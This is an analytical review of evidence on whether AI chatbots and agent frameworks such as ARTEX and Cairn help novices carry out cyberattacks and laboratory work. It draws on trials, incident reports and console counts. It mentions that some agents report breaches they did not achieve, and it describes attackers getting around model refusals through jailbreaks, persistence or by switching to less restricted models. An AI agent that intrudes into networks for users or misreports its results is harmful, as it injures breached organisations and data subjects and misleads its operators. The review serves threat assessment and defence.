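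AISI's internal studies had more favourable results. Novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The extra interaction may have helped them, but persistent people may also ask more questions and be more likely to succeed anyway. Showing uplift also requires a comparison with novices who don't have the model.

Active Site's trial also removed some obstacles that an amateur would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the necessary materials, and they did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project. A modest gain under those conditions might therefore make little difference to someone without a laboratory.

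### Why computer tasks and laboratory tasks differ

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares several of these trials, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The estimates are consistent with this, with a 3.4-fold rise in accuracy on digital tasks and an uncertain 1.4-fold rise in success on laboratory tasks. But the tasks, participants and scoring all differed, so the two figures can't show exactly how much of the gap is due to physical work.

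There are good reasons to expect a gap between computer and laboratory tasks. On a computer, an agent can act on the model's output directly and try again within seconds if something fails, and the user may not need to understand what went wrong. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out the model's instructions by hand and judge whether the result looks right. An experiment often takes days to fail, and the person then has to describe the problem well enough for the model to help.

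Some of the skill involved is tacit, learned through practice and hard to put into words. An experienced technician may see at once that a sample looks wrong when a novice wouldn't know what to look for. This may be why participants valued videos so highly. A language model also can't supply missing instruments or materials.

Components should add more to computer tasks than to laboratory work, where an agent can take over the reading, calculation and data analysis but the novice still has to do the experiment. In Zhang and Knight's trial, the largest gap was on a programming task. Participants averaged 78 per cent with AI and 17 per cent without it, even though they had to pass work to and from the AI themselves, a step an agent would remove. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that every agent tested in one benchmark beat the median human expert on digital biology tasks. Such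 an agent could leave practical work as the main obstacle, but it would not make the novice any better at that work.

This distinction would weaken if software could control more of the laboratory, because users might need less manual skill, though they would still need access to the equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the effect of models with added scaffolding, such as tools that automate laboratory work.

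### What the participants had

The table shows how relevant each study is to components. The first six studies are trials that compared people with and without AI, and the last two are less controlled.

| Study | Help from AI | Age of the models | Bearing on components |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's intrusion trial (Aguirre and colleagues) | Chatbots | Up to August 2025 | Very little |
| Novice attackers (Che and colleagues) | Code written by models | Mid-2025 | Very little |
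| Biology problems (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) | Chatbots and a web research tool | First half of 2025 | Slight, since the tool's effect is not separate |
| Attack planning (Gupta and colleagues) | Conversations with one model | Unreleased model, results from July 2026 | Very little |
| Los Alamos pilot | Chatbot with a research mode | Late 2024 | Slight, for the same reason |
| Active Site's laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | Chatbots | Mid-2025 | Very little |
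| NeuroGrid contest (Help Net Security) | Agents with tool connections | Not specified | Some, but teams chose their own group |
| RAND's follow-up (Sperisen and colleagues) | Ready-made agent | Early 2026 | Some, but the model changed too and no novices took part |

None of these studies randomly assigned novices to use the same model either in a chat window or in an agent. The existing results could serve as a baseline if someone repeated the same tasks with agents.

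The age of the models is a problem for any use of these results. Active Site finished its sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, while RAND's trial ended in January and its results appeared in May. Models can also change during a trial. Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks, so the help available to the AI group changed partway through. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on such trials and describe shared libraries of standard tasks and evaluation systems that track versions as emerging remedies. These would make it easier to repeat a trial when a new model or agent comes out.

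RAND's original trial is already a poor guide to intrusion, because within months an agent could solve challenges that the trial's participants could not. The laboratory results are probably going out of date more slowly, because even if newer models make fewer mistakes about materials and methods, novices still have to learn the practical work.

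## What have amateurs done with off-the-shelf agents?

Hobbyists began building agents within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, and most of their agents failed harmlessly. Auto-GPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published at the end of that month, took a goal in plain English, had the model split it into steps and worked through them. Days later the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI, a similar loop in little more than 100 lines of code. Both projects quickly became famous on GitHub. But the agents tended to repeat steps or drift from the goal, and in METR's tests Auto-GPT did worse than a bare loop with the same model.

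ChaosGPT was a stunt built on Auto-GPT. In April 2023 an anonymous user gave the software a list of goals that included destroying humanity, and posted the results online. The agent searched the web for the most powerful nuclear weapons, saved some notes and published a few threats on Twitter. Auto-GPT let anyone set a model to work on a terrible goal, but the model could do almost nothing to achieve it.

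By 2026 amateurs could run much better models in the same kind of loop. OpenClaw, which the programmer Peter Steinberger first released under another name in late 2025, runs on the user's own computer. Users send it instructions through chat apps and don't need to know how to program. With access to their email, files and browser, it can sort an inbox or fill in a form. At least one criminal has built an operation on it.

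### Chatbots in Japan

The early criminal cases involved chatbots rather than agents. In May 2024 police arrested an unemployed 25-year-old from Kawasaki for creating a virus with generative AI. The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) describes the case as probably Japan's first of this kind. The virus was meant to encrypt a victim's data and demand cryptocurrency.

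Early the next year, police accused three school pupils of using ChatGPT to help make a program that opened mobile-phone contracts in other people's names. The pupils allegedly sold at least 2,500 contracts for about 7.5 million yen ($50,000), according to VnExpress' *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts*. The scheme also depended on stolen data, and they had allegedly bought more than 3.3 billion stolen IDs and passwords from someone they met online.

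In a third, larger case, Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that a boy from Osaka used a program he had created with ChatGPT to take about 7.25 million sets of membership information from a chain of internet cafes. He admitted the charges. *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* reports that police arrested a second suspect in July 2026, an 18-year-old company employee who denies parts of the allegations.

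Age is a poor measure of skill, though newspapers often treat the age of such suspects as evidence that AI has made hacking easy. The Osaka boy told investigators that he found it fun to look for weaknesses in systems, and someone with that hobby may know more about such weaknesses than most adults. In all three cases the person still had to run the program and deal with whatever went wrong.

### Extortion and ransomware in 2025

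Coding agents changed that division of work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent searched for ways in, entered networks, sorted the stolen files and worked out how much each victim could pay. The criminal gave it a file of standing instructions on preferred methods, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 from each victim.

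Anthropic calls this operation sophisticated and doesn't describe the person as unskilled. Someone who can write down a working method for attacking a company's network already knows a good deal. Anthropic describes a gain in labour, since one operator could have the effect of a whole team.

The same report has a better example of an actor who lacked skill. A seller in the UK, active since at least January 2025, offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that this person could not write the encryption or fix faults without the model. This is fairly strong evidence because it concerns what the seller could not do alone. But the seller did have the skills to package a product, price it in three tiers and advertise it. Anthropic does not say how many copies were sold.

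Anthropic's report also covers North Korean workers who obtained remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. The regime used to spend years training such workers. Anthropic found that the ones it observed apparently could not write basic code or correspond professionally in English without its model, yet they kept their jobs. The case is a poor guide to intrusion because they were doing ordinary office work, but it does show people sustaining, for months, a level of technical work they could not have reached unaided.

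### Six hundred firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group gained access to more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) attributes this to login pages exposed to the internet and weak passwords with no second login step. In several organisations, the intruder also took the full database of staff credentials and tried to reach the backups, which often precedes a ransomware attack.

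Models from at least two commercial providers wrote the attack plans and most of the custom software. The actor ran the tools, and once gave a model the layout of a victim's network and asked how to get further into it. AWS rates the actor's own ability as low to medium. The best evidence for this is the actor's notes, which record repeated failures whenever a target had installed its updates or closed the relevant connections. The actor could follow a plan but could not work out why a step had failed or think of another way. At one victim, the actor noted that the important systems were "well-protected".

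The AWS analysts also point to clumsy code with needless comments, which suggests that a model wrote the software and nobody tidied it up. This evidence is weaker, because an expert in a hurry might leave the code in the same state.

It is also unclear how much of the campaign required AI. Criminals were trying common passwords on exposed devices long before language models existed. AWS estimates that the scale would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the software and the planning, but its analysts had no similar campaign without AI to compare it with.

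### Fourteen companies

The fullest record of an amateur at work comes from a stolen copy of Claude Code. OALABS, a malware research group, obtained it after a friend found an intruder on a server and downloaded the intruder's working files. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the group's report, draws on more than 1,000 agent sessions documenting breaches of at least 14 companies. The logs include the intruder's requests, the tools the agent used and the model's reasoning.

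The agent had belonged to a software developer who used it to design websites. The intruder broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied everything on it two weeks later. He kept other stolen copies, so he seems to have done this routinely. A novice might struggle to install an agent or pay for one, but the intruder took agents that other people had already set up.

The attacker's requests were short and vague. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the agent filled the gaps by looking for weaknesses, writing the code, checking that it had worked and collecting the data. He still used more than 70 sessions for every company breached, so he did much more than give one order and wait for the result.

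Safeguards seldom stopped him. Claude produced nine policy blocks and Codex one, and he got around most of them. The models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were at least a generation old, and OALABS thinks their age may have helped him. Its researchers still oppose stricter refusals, because his requests resembled those of professionals hired to test companies' security.

He made basic mistakes. He asked the agent to improve his résumé, which included his full name, location and education, and later confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe that he is a young man in Addis Ababa. They found no sign that he made any money. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports that an attempt to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency failed.

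### Later cases in 2026

In July, police in Phuket arrested a 26-year-old fugitive who had taught himself hacking with chatbots. The OECD's *Thai Fugitive Uses AI Chatbots to Learn Hacking, Commits Cybercrimes* (2026) records that he tried to delete his own arrest warrants from police databases and later attacked a gaming website, which lost over 200,000 baht (a few thousand US dollars). He used the chatbots to learn, so he may have acquired some real skill.

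In August, the security company Cisco Talos published a broader collection, *Keep going bro, you've got this*. It examines prompt logs and other files that attackers had left exposed, and compares people of very different ability.

One man who knew little about programming had a model build software for flooding websites with traffic. He seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions. He met objections from the model only after it had delivered a working version, and then had to argue for every repair. Another operator, a French speaker, used AI to turn published research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing login details. The files that Talos recovered contained data from 54 of the 9,180 addresses on the system's target list, or 0.6 per cent.

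Talos concluded that prior skill largely determines what an attacker gets from AI. Beginners could make something that worked but had trouble improving or maintaining it. Axios, summarising the finding in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), reported that novices rarely got past making tools.

In October, police in Seoul announced the arrest of seven people over the theft of 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations, including hospitals, universities and golf courses. The alleged ringleader, aged 32, had studied arts and physical education. According to a Taiwanese news report, *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026), he had been breaking into organisations since September 2025 with a conventional scanner. At the end of August 2026 he added a coding agent and ARTEX, one of the frameworks in CISA's alert, and then breached 60 companies in 44 days.

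Of these cases, this one comes closest to measuring uplift, because the same man worked both with and without the tools. He had breached about 30 organisations in the previous year, so his rate rose roughly fifteenfold. Some of the rise may be due to his extra year of practice, or to investigators finding recent victims more easily. He also adopted the coding agent and the framework together, so the figures do not show how much either would have helped alone.

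In the most recent case, which the security firm SOCRadar described on 20 November, a French speaker attacked more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls with an agent whose safeguards he had bypassed. He typed his orders in misspelled everyday French and left the technical work to the agent. Faisal (2026), in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*, reports 1,801 orders and 5,779 requests to the model over nine days. He was at the keyboard most of the time, giving about 200 orders a day with only about three model requests for each, though the agent may have supplied nearly all the expertise.

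### How good is the evidence for "low-skill"?

The security writer Schneier, in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, distinguishes skill from ability. Script kiddies had the ability to attack a computer but not the skill, and AI is widening the gap between the two. Investigators can see what an attack achieved but have to work out how much of it the attacker understood.

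Skill ratings usually rely on the user's prompts, which are easy to misread. Kashif treats vague requests, typos and bad grammar as signs of inexperience. But an expert may also type only two words if the agent needs no more, and mistakes by someone working in a second language aren't evidence of how much they know about networks. Basic questions and failed attempts to fix problems are better evidence. By that standard, the ransomware seller and the firewall intruder have the best-supported ratings, and neither was a complete beginner.

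"Skill" also covers several abilities, and a person can have some without the others. Talos rated one man who ran a huge bulk-email operation as an intermediate-to-advanced mail operator but a novice-to-intermediate programmer. He understood how email providers judge a sender, and he often noticed when the AI's figures were impossible. Calling him low-skill would overlook this knowledge, which his business depended on.

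Such distinctions tend to disappear in retelling. Talos rated the French-speaking operator novice-to-intermediate at software development and intermediate at running systems and attacks, but Axios repeated only the software development rating. In the Seoul case, the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*, presented the ringleader as evidence that anyone can now hack with AI. The ringleader had no degree in computing, but he had carried out mock attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022, as 何 reports, and Yonhap's *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) cites police as saying that he learned his skills there.

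Anthropic's own labels can mislead in the same way. Its August 2025 report uses the heading "No-code malware development campaign" for the case of a Russian speaker who understood Windows internals and low-level programming, and who chose to let the model write the code.

Many of these ratings come from companies that sell protection, and they can sell more of it if amateurs seem dangerous. AWS, for instance, ends its account by advising readers to switch on several of its own security services. The companies report failures as well as successes, so their accounts aren't just advertising. But outsiders can rarely check the ratings, because the full logs contain victims' data and usable attack methods.

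Selection bias is a harder problem. Talos, AWS, OALABS and SOCRadar could study these people because they had left their files where others could find them. Cases found this way seldom include careful attackers, skilled or not, or beginners who tried an agent for a weekend, broke into nothing and gave up. They therefore show that people with modest skills can breach real organisations with an agent, but can't be used to estimate what share of those who try succeed.

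Research on criminal communities misses different things than the case reports do, and its findings are less alarming. Hughes and colleagues found that AI-assisted coding had spread widely in the underground from the start of 2026, but that only people with existing skills used it effectively. This can be reconciled with the cases, because most of the successful "amateurs" already had some relevant competence, such as running servers or testing security, and used the agent for the programming they couldn't do themselves. Evidence that an agent is enough for someone with no relevant skills comes mainly from the 14-company and European bank cases, and in both the man's skill was judged largely from how he wrote to his agent.

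### What did people add to the agents?

The cases vary in how much the person built around the ready-made software.

| Case | Ready-made software | What the person added |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations (Anthropic) | Claude Code | A file of instructions and existing security tools |
| Firewalls (AWS) | Commercial AI services and open-source security tools; no agent framework named | Plans and scripts that the models wrote |
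| 14 companies (OALABS) | Stolen copies of Claude Code and Codex | Mostly prompts, and tools that the model wrote |
| Attacks on Telegram apps (Cisco Talos) | OpenClaw | A persona, memory, written methods and a second bot to coordinate the work |
| 60 Korean companies (何) | A coding agent and ARTEX | Not reported |

The man with the stolen agents apparently didn't need a framework built for attacks, because the model wrote the specialised tools as he went along. Withholding such frameworks would have done little to stop him, at least against the companies he breached.

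When people did add components, much of what they added was text, which is easy to copy. The file in the extortion case contained its author's own expertise, so a less skilled person who obtained it would start with part of that knowledge.

The Telegram case is a rare example of the same framework used with different models. A Spanish-speaking operator had set up OpenClaw as a permanent attacker with its own identity and memory. The first model refused to look for weaknesses in other people's apps, and the operator spent a long time trying to persuade it. A model without such restrictions did the work quickly, then copied one app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users. The framework made the work continuous, but it could not overcome a model's refusals. Talos doesn't rate the operator's skill, but some of the results, including a rebuilt copy of a victim's app with a separate control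 program, suggest a capable person.

### What the agents did not supply

Few of these people chose their victims well. The French-speaking operator's list had no pattern by country or industry, and the firewall intruder took whatever was open and moved on from anything that wasn't. One would-be bug hunter in Talos's collection kept asking for critical flaws of every kind at once, then told the model to be more creative when it found nothing useful. Another operator, a junior security tester, let an agent try about 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked. An experienced attacker would probably have known sooner that the approach was hopeless. The main exception is the extortion case, where the agent helped decide which networks to enter and which data to take.

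Poor concealment is the failing that all the exposed operators share, but that is partly because investigators would not otherwise have found them, so it may be less common among novices in general. Still, agents create a new way to get caught because they keep detailed records of users' requests. Someone who doesn't understand the software may not know those records exist. The man in Addis Ababa gave his own name to an agent that could break into companies, and the agent didn't stop him.

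Making money was even harder. Anthropic lists the extortionist's demands but no payments. The Korean group asked 38 victims for a combined 360 million won, roughly US$250,000, and *KI-Hacker erbeutet 8,2 Millionen Datensätze für nur 210 Dollar* (Parzl, 2026) puts the ransom at only $210. In the 14-company case, the agent estimated what the stolen data was worth and suggested ways to sell it. Most of the policy blocks came at this stage, since professional security testers have no reason to sell a company's data.

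The people who made money had simpler schemes. The Japanese pupils sold phone contracts to ready buyers. A Turkish-speaking operator in the Talos study received payments for mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines, though Talos could not connect the mining software to AI. A better coding agent doesn't provide the two things extortion requires, a victim who believes the threat and a way to collect the payment without being traced.

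However, the harm to victims doesn't depend on how much the attacker earns. Criminals had the Korean data whether or not anyone paid, and it included 1.22 million records from a funeral company and sensitive information about children at private academies.

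## What happened when ARTEX and Cairn were released to everyone?

When the alleged ringleader in Seoul started using ARTEX at the end of August 2026, the framework had been public for two months at most. ARTEX is open-source software for penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a client's systems with permission to find weak points. The user plugs in a model and sets a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX starts a group of agents that divide the work. Cox (2026) reports in *I’m not going to remove the repository* that ARTEX can complete a whole intrusion in a few hours.

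Cairn works similarly but has a broader purpose. Its author describes it as a new multi-agent design and denies having built it for attacks. Like ARTEX, it is free and comes without a model.

### Release, misuse and withdrawal

Sources disagree about when ARTEX first appeared. The FBI's alert of 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), gives July, while Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) gives August. The FBI traces malicious campaigns back to August or earlier, so misuse followed within weeks on either date.

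ARTEX's author, a Chinese security engineer, said the tool was for authorised tests within an agreed scope. Security companies soon linked it to intrusions, including some by groups aligned with governments. On 8 October the author took the code down, saying that malicious actors had abused the tool and denying responsibility for their crimes. The author also said later versions would be closed source.

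By then other people had copies. One of them released an English translation the same day, and a paid version also circulated. In late November, Cox interviewed several people who were still giving the framework away (*‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, 2026).

The translation became far more popular than the original. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that by 24 November the translation had nearly 18,500 stars, which programmers use to bookmark projects they like. The FBI estimates that the original gathered 1,500 to 2,000 in ten weeks. But stars measure curiosity more than use, and defenders also had good reason to look at the code.

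### Counting the consoles

An ARTEX user directs the agents from a console, a web page that runs on the user's own server. The console doesn't need to be visible from the open internet, but many consoles are, and companies that scan the internet can count them.

*ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reported on 5 November that one of these companies, Censys, had found 1,465 exposed hosts. The FBI's alert, which also drew on Censys, put the number at over 1,600. In a later count covering 1 June to 24 November, the security company Intezer found 8,427 exposed consoles. Of these, 7,596 (90 per cent) first appeared after the author had withdrawn the code.

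The figures of 1,600 and 8,427 aren't directly comparable, because Censys reported consoles that were exposed at around the same time, while Intezer counted every internet address where one had ever appeared. The difference therefore doesn't mean that ARTEX use grew fivefold in three weeks. Intezer found 900 to 1,300 new consoles each week after the withdrawal, so its running total would already have been between about 4,400 and 6,000 when Censys reported 1,465. The early-November figures are better compared with the 4,200 or so consoles that Intezer found online in the last week of its data, which still suggests that the number online more than doubled during November.

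This growth began before the withdrawal, although The Hacker News presents it as the opposite of what the withdrawal was supposed to achieve. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, but the total had reached 831 by 8 October, so an average of well over 100 a week must have appeared in September and early October. Growth then sped up, but publicity increased too. On 20 November, a week after the FBI's alert, people made a new copy of the English translation about every two minutes. The withdrawal failed to stop the spread, but we can't tell from these counts whether ARTEX would have spread faster or slower if the author had left it up.

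Many of the consoles don't belong to attackers. *Сотні хакерських ШІ інструментів Artex стали публічно доступними в інтернеті* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, according to the Censys researcher Silas Cutler, authorised testers run many of them. Researchers also install the framework to study it, and so do red teams, the staff or contractors who attack an organisation to test its defences. Intezer probably also counted some consoles more than once, because a console that moves to another server gets a new address.

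TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed instances in Censys's data were running alongside other malicious tools. This is a reason for suspicion, but it is a poor estimate of the share that belongs to criminals, because professional testers use many of the same tools and a criminal may keep theirs on a different machine.

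The counts also leave out users who hide their consoles, as a careful attacker would. The FBI thinks the true number of installations is significantly higher than the number exposed. Over 800 of the consoles that Censys found didn't require a password, so careless users are probably overrepresented in the exposed group.

A large minority of ARTEX users seem to have kept the framework running. In Intezer's data, 1,458 consoles stayed reachable for 30 days or more. They are 17 per cent of the total, but between about a third and a half of those that appeared early enough to reach 30 days. Half of all consoles stayed reachable for no more than eight days, but that doesn't show that most people gave up. Consoles that first appeared in the last week of the data could not have been recorded for much longer than a week.

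ARTEX is the newest of the widely used offensive frameworks, and Intezer found it to be by far the most common. Intezer's count understates Cairn's use because Cairn was already online before June. *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Shadowserver, which also scans for such tools, had found about 4,200 exposed instances worldwide by the end of November.

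### A hundred websites for $5,000

The best evidence on costs comes from Cairn, because some of its users also left their consoles exposed. From about 2 October, Snorre Fagerland, of the security company NorForge, found about two dozen instances that criminals were using and watched them work. One user stole a large set of credit card data, and another tried to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Reuters then examined the records of the most prolific user, a Chinese-speaking hacker, and identified the victims. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) carries the Reuters story.

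This hacker began on 25 September with online shops and other commercial sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions to the agents were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long and named some preferred tactics. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100. Fagerland estimated that the agents had used about $5,000 worth of tokens. The campaign seemed to combine a DeepSeek model with Anthropic's Claude Code.

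With the figures rounded to 1,200 attempts and 100 breaches, the arithmetic is:

success rate = 100 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 8 per cent

cost per attempt = $5,000 ÷ 1,200 ≈ $4

cost per breach = $5,000 ÷ 100 = $50

The $50 covers all twelve attempts, including the failures, at just over $4 each. The hacker could fail that often because only one attempt had to succeed.

The real cost was probably higher, because the estimate covers only the use of models, not servers, any other software or the hacker's time. The estimate also depends on what Cairn recorded as a success, and agents sometimes report successes they haven't had. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents, and Cummins was investigating, but the other victims listed in the records did not reply to Reuters. If a quarter of the claimed breaches were false, the cost per breach would still be only $67.

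Some of the breaches may also have been minor. SharkNinja said that the affected site was standalone and held only product support information. Deere had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive data, and the Cummins site belonged to an outside vendor. Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker had taken, so $50 is the price of getting into a website, which may not give access to anything valuable.

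The campaign also replaced a lot of labour. Successful intrusions typically took around 23 hours, so a hundred of them add up to about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The agents did this in about three weeks by running, on average, four to five of the eventually successful intrusions at a time, alongside the failed attempts. An expert might have needed far fewer hours per site, but would have had to spend them at the keyboard.

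### Other campaigns

Attackers took up these frameworks quickly. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), Google described the more advanced attackers in September as beginning to move from basic prompts to agents. By 30 October the company was publishing advice on highly automated intrusions. In mid-November, Google Threat Intelligence Group judged in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that this activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

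*The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) collects findings from several companies. CrowdStrike saw one group use ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. Palo Alto Networks reported that Chinese-speaking hackers used Cairn in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Google found Cairn in an intrusion into the US aerospace sector, and Amazon found campaigns by several groups using ARTEX, but neither finding includes a total number of victims.

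The published figures are hard to compare because some count organisations that attackers tried to break into, while others count breaches or people whose data was stolen.

| Campaign | Framework | Reported scale | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking hacker, September to October (Claims Journal) | Cairn | Over 1,200 sites, over 100 breached | Attempts and breaches |
| Chinese-speaking hackers, August to September (Sabin) | Cairn | 25 operations, at least 19 organisations | Organisations attacked |
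| One group over 11 days in October (Sabin) | ARTEX | Over 200 organisations | Organisations targeted |
| ConnectWise, a supplier of backup services (JC Post) | ARTEX | Over 2,250 customer accounts | Attempted sign-ins |
| South Korean financial institutions (JC Post) | ARTEX | About 67,000 people | People whose data the attackers took |
| The Seoul group over 44 days | ARTEX and a coding agent | 60 companies | Breaches |

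The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access, the kind of control an administrator has, in under three hours. Canadian officials described incidents at a similar speed. These are the fastest cases, and the typical time in the Cairn campaign was 23 hours.

A large number of victims doesn't by itself show that AI made the difference. Sabin also describes an attack that spread malicious code to about 178 major websites in less than a day through a service they all used, apparently without AI.

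National figures are no more helpful. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies that help victims recover told Reuters they had seen 30 to 100 per cent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, but those figures don't separate attacks that used a framework from the rest. Greig also lists recent breaches at several federal departments, but without evidence that a framework was used in each one, and CISA would not say how many agencies the frameworks had affected.

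### Three attacks in Japan

AI's role varied considerably across three cases from Japan. TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, examined servers that the attackers had left exposed. The Hacker News summarises the findings in *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

In the first case, an open-source framework called CyberStrikeAI did most of the work, splitting it among 44 agents. Over a short period in October, it tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and wrote a report on each in the same format. In the other two cases, people led the attacks. One operator used a model to speed up planning and tool development in a 24-day campaign that stole property records, login details and email. The other, whom TrendAI considers experienced, ran at least six campaigns between January and October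 and used AI only to help develop tools and scripts.

The framework could put many organisations through the same process, but the clearest theft happened in a case that a person led. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and TrendAI could not tell which models the attackers had used, so the models' strength may explain some of the difference. TrendAI judges that AI has given attackers a larger workforce, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

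According to The Hacker News, attackers had already used CyberStrikeAI in a campaign against FortiGate firewalls. The low-to-medium-skilled intruder that AWS described attacked the same product at the start of the year, but AWS named no agent framework in that case. If the two campaigns were the same, some of the success that AWS credited to commercial models may have come from CyberStrikeAI, a ready-made component.

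### Stolen access to models

ARTEX is free to download, but each request to a hosted model costs money, and a long campaign needs many of them. Some attackers avoid the bill by stealing access. Amazon found groups with links to China using ARTEX to steal the keys that let customers use AI models. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the agents that searched for more, an operation Amazon describes as self-sustaining. The second attacker in TrendAI's study also went after AI services, apparently to get large amounts of computing cheaply.

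When this works, the owner of the stolen key pays the $4 per attempt. Using a stolen key also makes it harder for the company hosting the model to stop the attacker, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer and the attacker may have other keys.

These thefts suggest that the model is already the scarcer part for at least some attackers. They don't show that it contributes more, because anything people can copy without limit tends to be free, however useful it is.

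The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX tended to choose cheap models whose safeguards did not hinder them. This suggests they did not always need the most capable model. The finding also fits the Telegram case, where the operator had to switch to a less restricted model.

### Who used the frameworks?

Many of the known users already had skills or government backing before they used a framework. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed actors and later reported that prominent state-backed groups in China were using ARTEX. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), CrowdStrike blames the campaign against 200 organisations on a group it calls Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike uses "Panda" for groups it links to China. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had used Cairn to break into several Asian universities.

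The criminal users' skill levels are harder to judge. The alleged ringleader in Seoul had worked in security testing. The Chinese-speaking hacker in the Reuters story had favorite tactics, which a complete beginner would probably lack, but nobody has published anything about that person's training.

Skilled people who are short of staff can also gain from a framework. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Google made a similar point in September. An experienced criminal working alone has few resources in this sense, and agents that work through the night can stand in for colleagues. Readers can easily mistake such a finding for evidence about novices.

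The selection bias in the amateur cases applies here too. Security companies watch state-backed groups especially closely because their customers fear these groups. Nothing is publicly known about the owners of thousands of exposed consoles.

### What did the frameworks add?

The FBI said in its November alert that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex operations against many targets at once. CISA, by contrast, sees the frameworks as using familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, only faster and at larger scale.

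Both could be right, because a technique that professionals have used for years is new to someone who could never carry it out before. CISA would then see nothing unfamiliar in a victim's records, even though a year earlier the attacker could not have broken in.

CISA can check its claim by comparing the incidents it has responded to with older attacks. To support its own claim, the FBI would need to know who the attackers were and what they could do without the framework. The FBI's alert doesn't describe any attacker whom investigators had shown to be unskilled. It lists the lower barrier to entry under a heading that covers potential uses as well as observed capabilities, and one of the two campaigns it singles out is the ConnectWise attack.

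Even so, ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) repeats the claim that the tool automates hacking "even for people with minimal computer skills".

The FBI's 5 December notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), widened the warning from ARTEX to automated attacks in general, calling ARTEX "one example of a broader shift". Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no victims and announced no arrests. Outsiders therefore have no new information about the attackers' skill.

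Fagerland's observations challenge CISA's view. In one case the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they looked for related systems and, after hours of trial and error, reported a way into one of them. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said such solutions were "not script kiddie stuff". The hacker had given only brief general instructions, so the agents must have worked out the details. This is good evidence that an agent can do things a novice could not, though it only weakly suggests that the hacker was a novice.

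Amazon reports that the hackers in the university breaches used Cairn to find what may have been a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. If so, they exploited a weakness that was not previously available to them, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of CISA's statement. But CISA may mean only that the kinds of weakness are the same. A new flaw of a familiar type would fit that reading, as would TrendAI's remark about unlocked doors.

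The models probably supplied most of the ingenuity. Finding a subtle flaw takes knowledge and reasoning, and neither ARTEX nor Cairn has a model of its own to provide them, although a framework's tools and written instructions can guide an agent. The framework probably kept the search going for 23 hours, passed findings between agents and ran the same process on many sites. Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks told Axios that open-weight models are approaching the abilities of the best closed ones, and that together with tools like ARTEX and Cairn they are "really hitting organizations hard".

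The timing is consistent with this view. Cairn was online before June, but the campaigns that security companies have described began in August. The models may not have been good enough before then. But it may also have taken attackers a few months to find the framework, or investigators a few months to notice the attacks.

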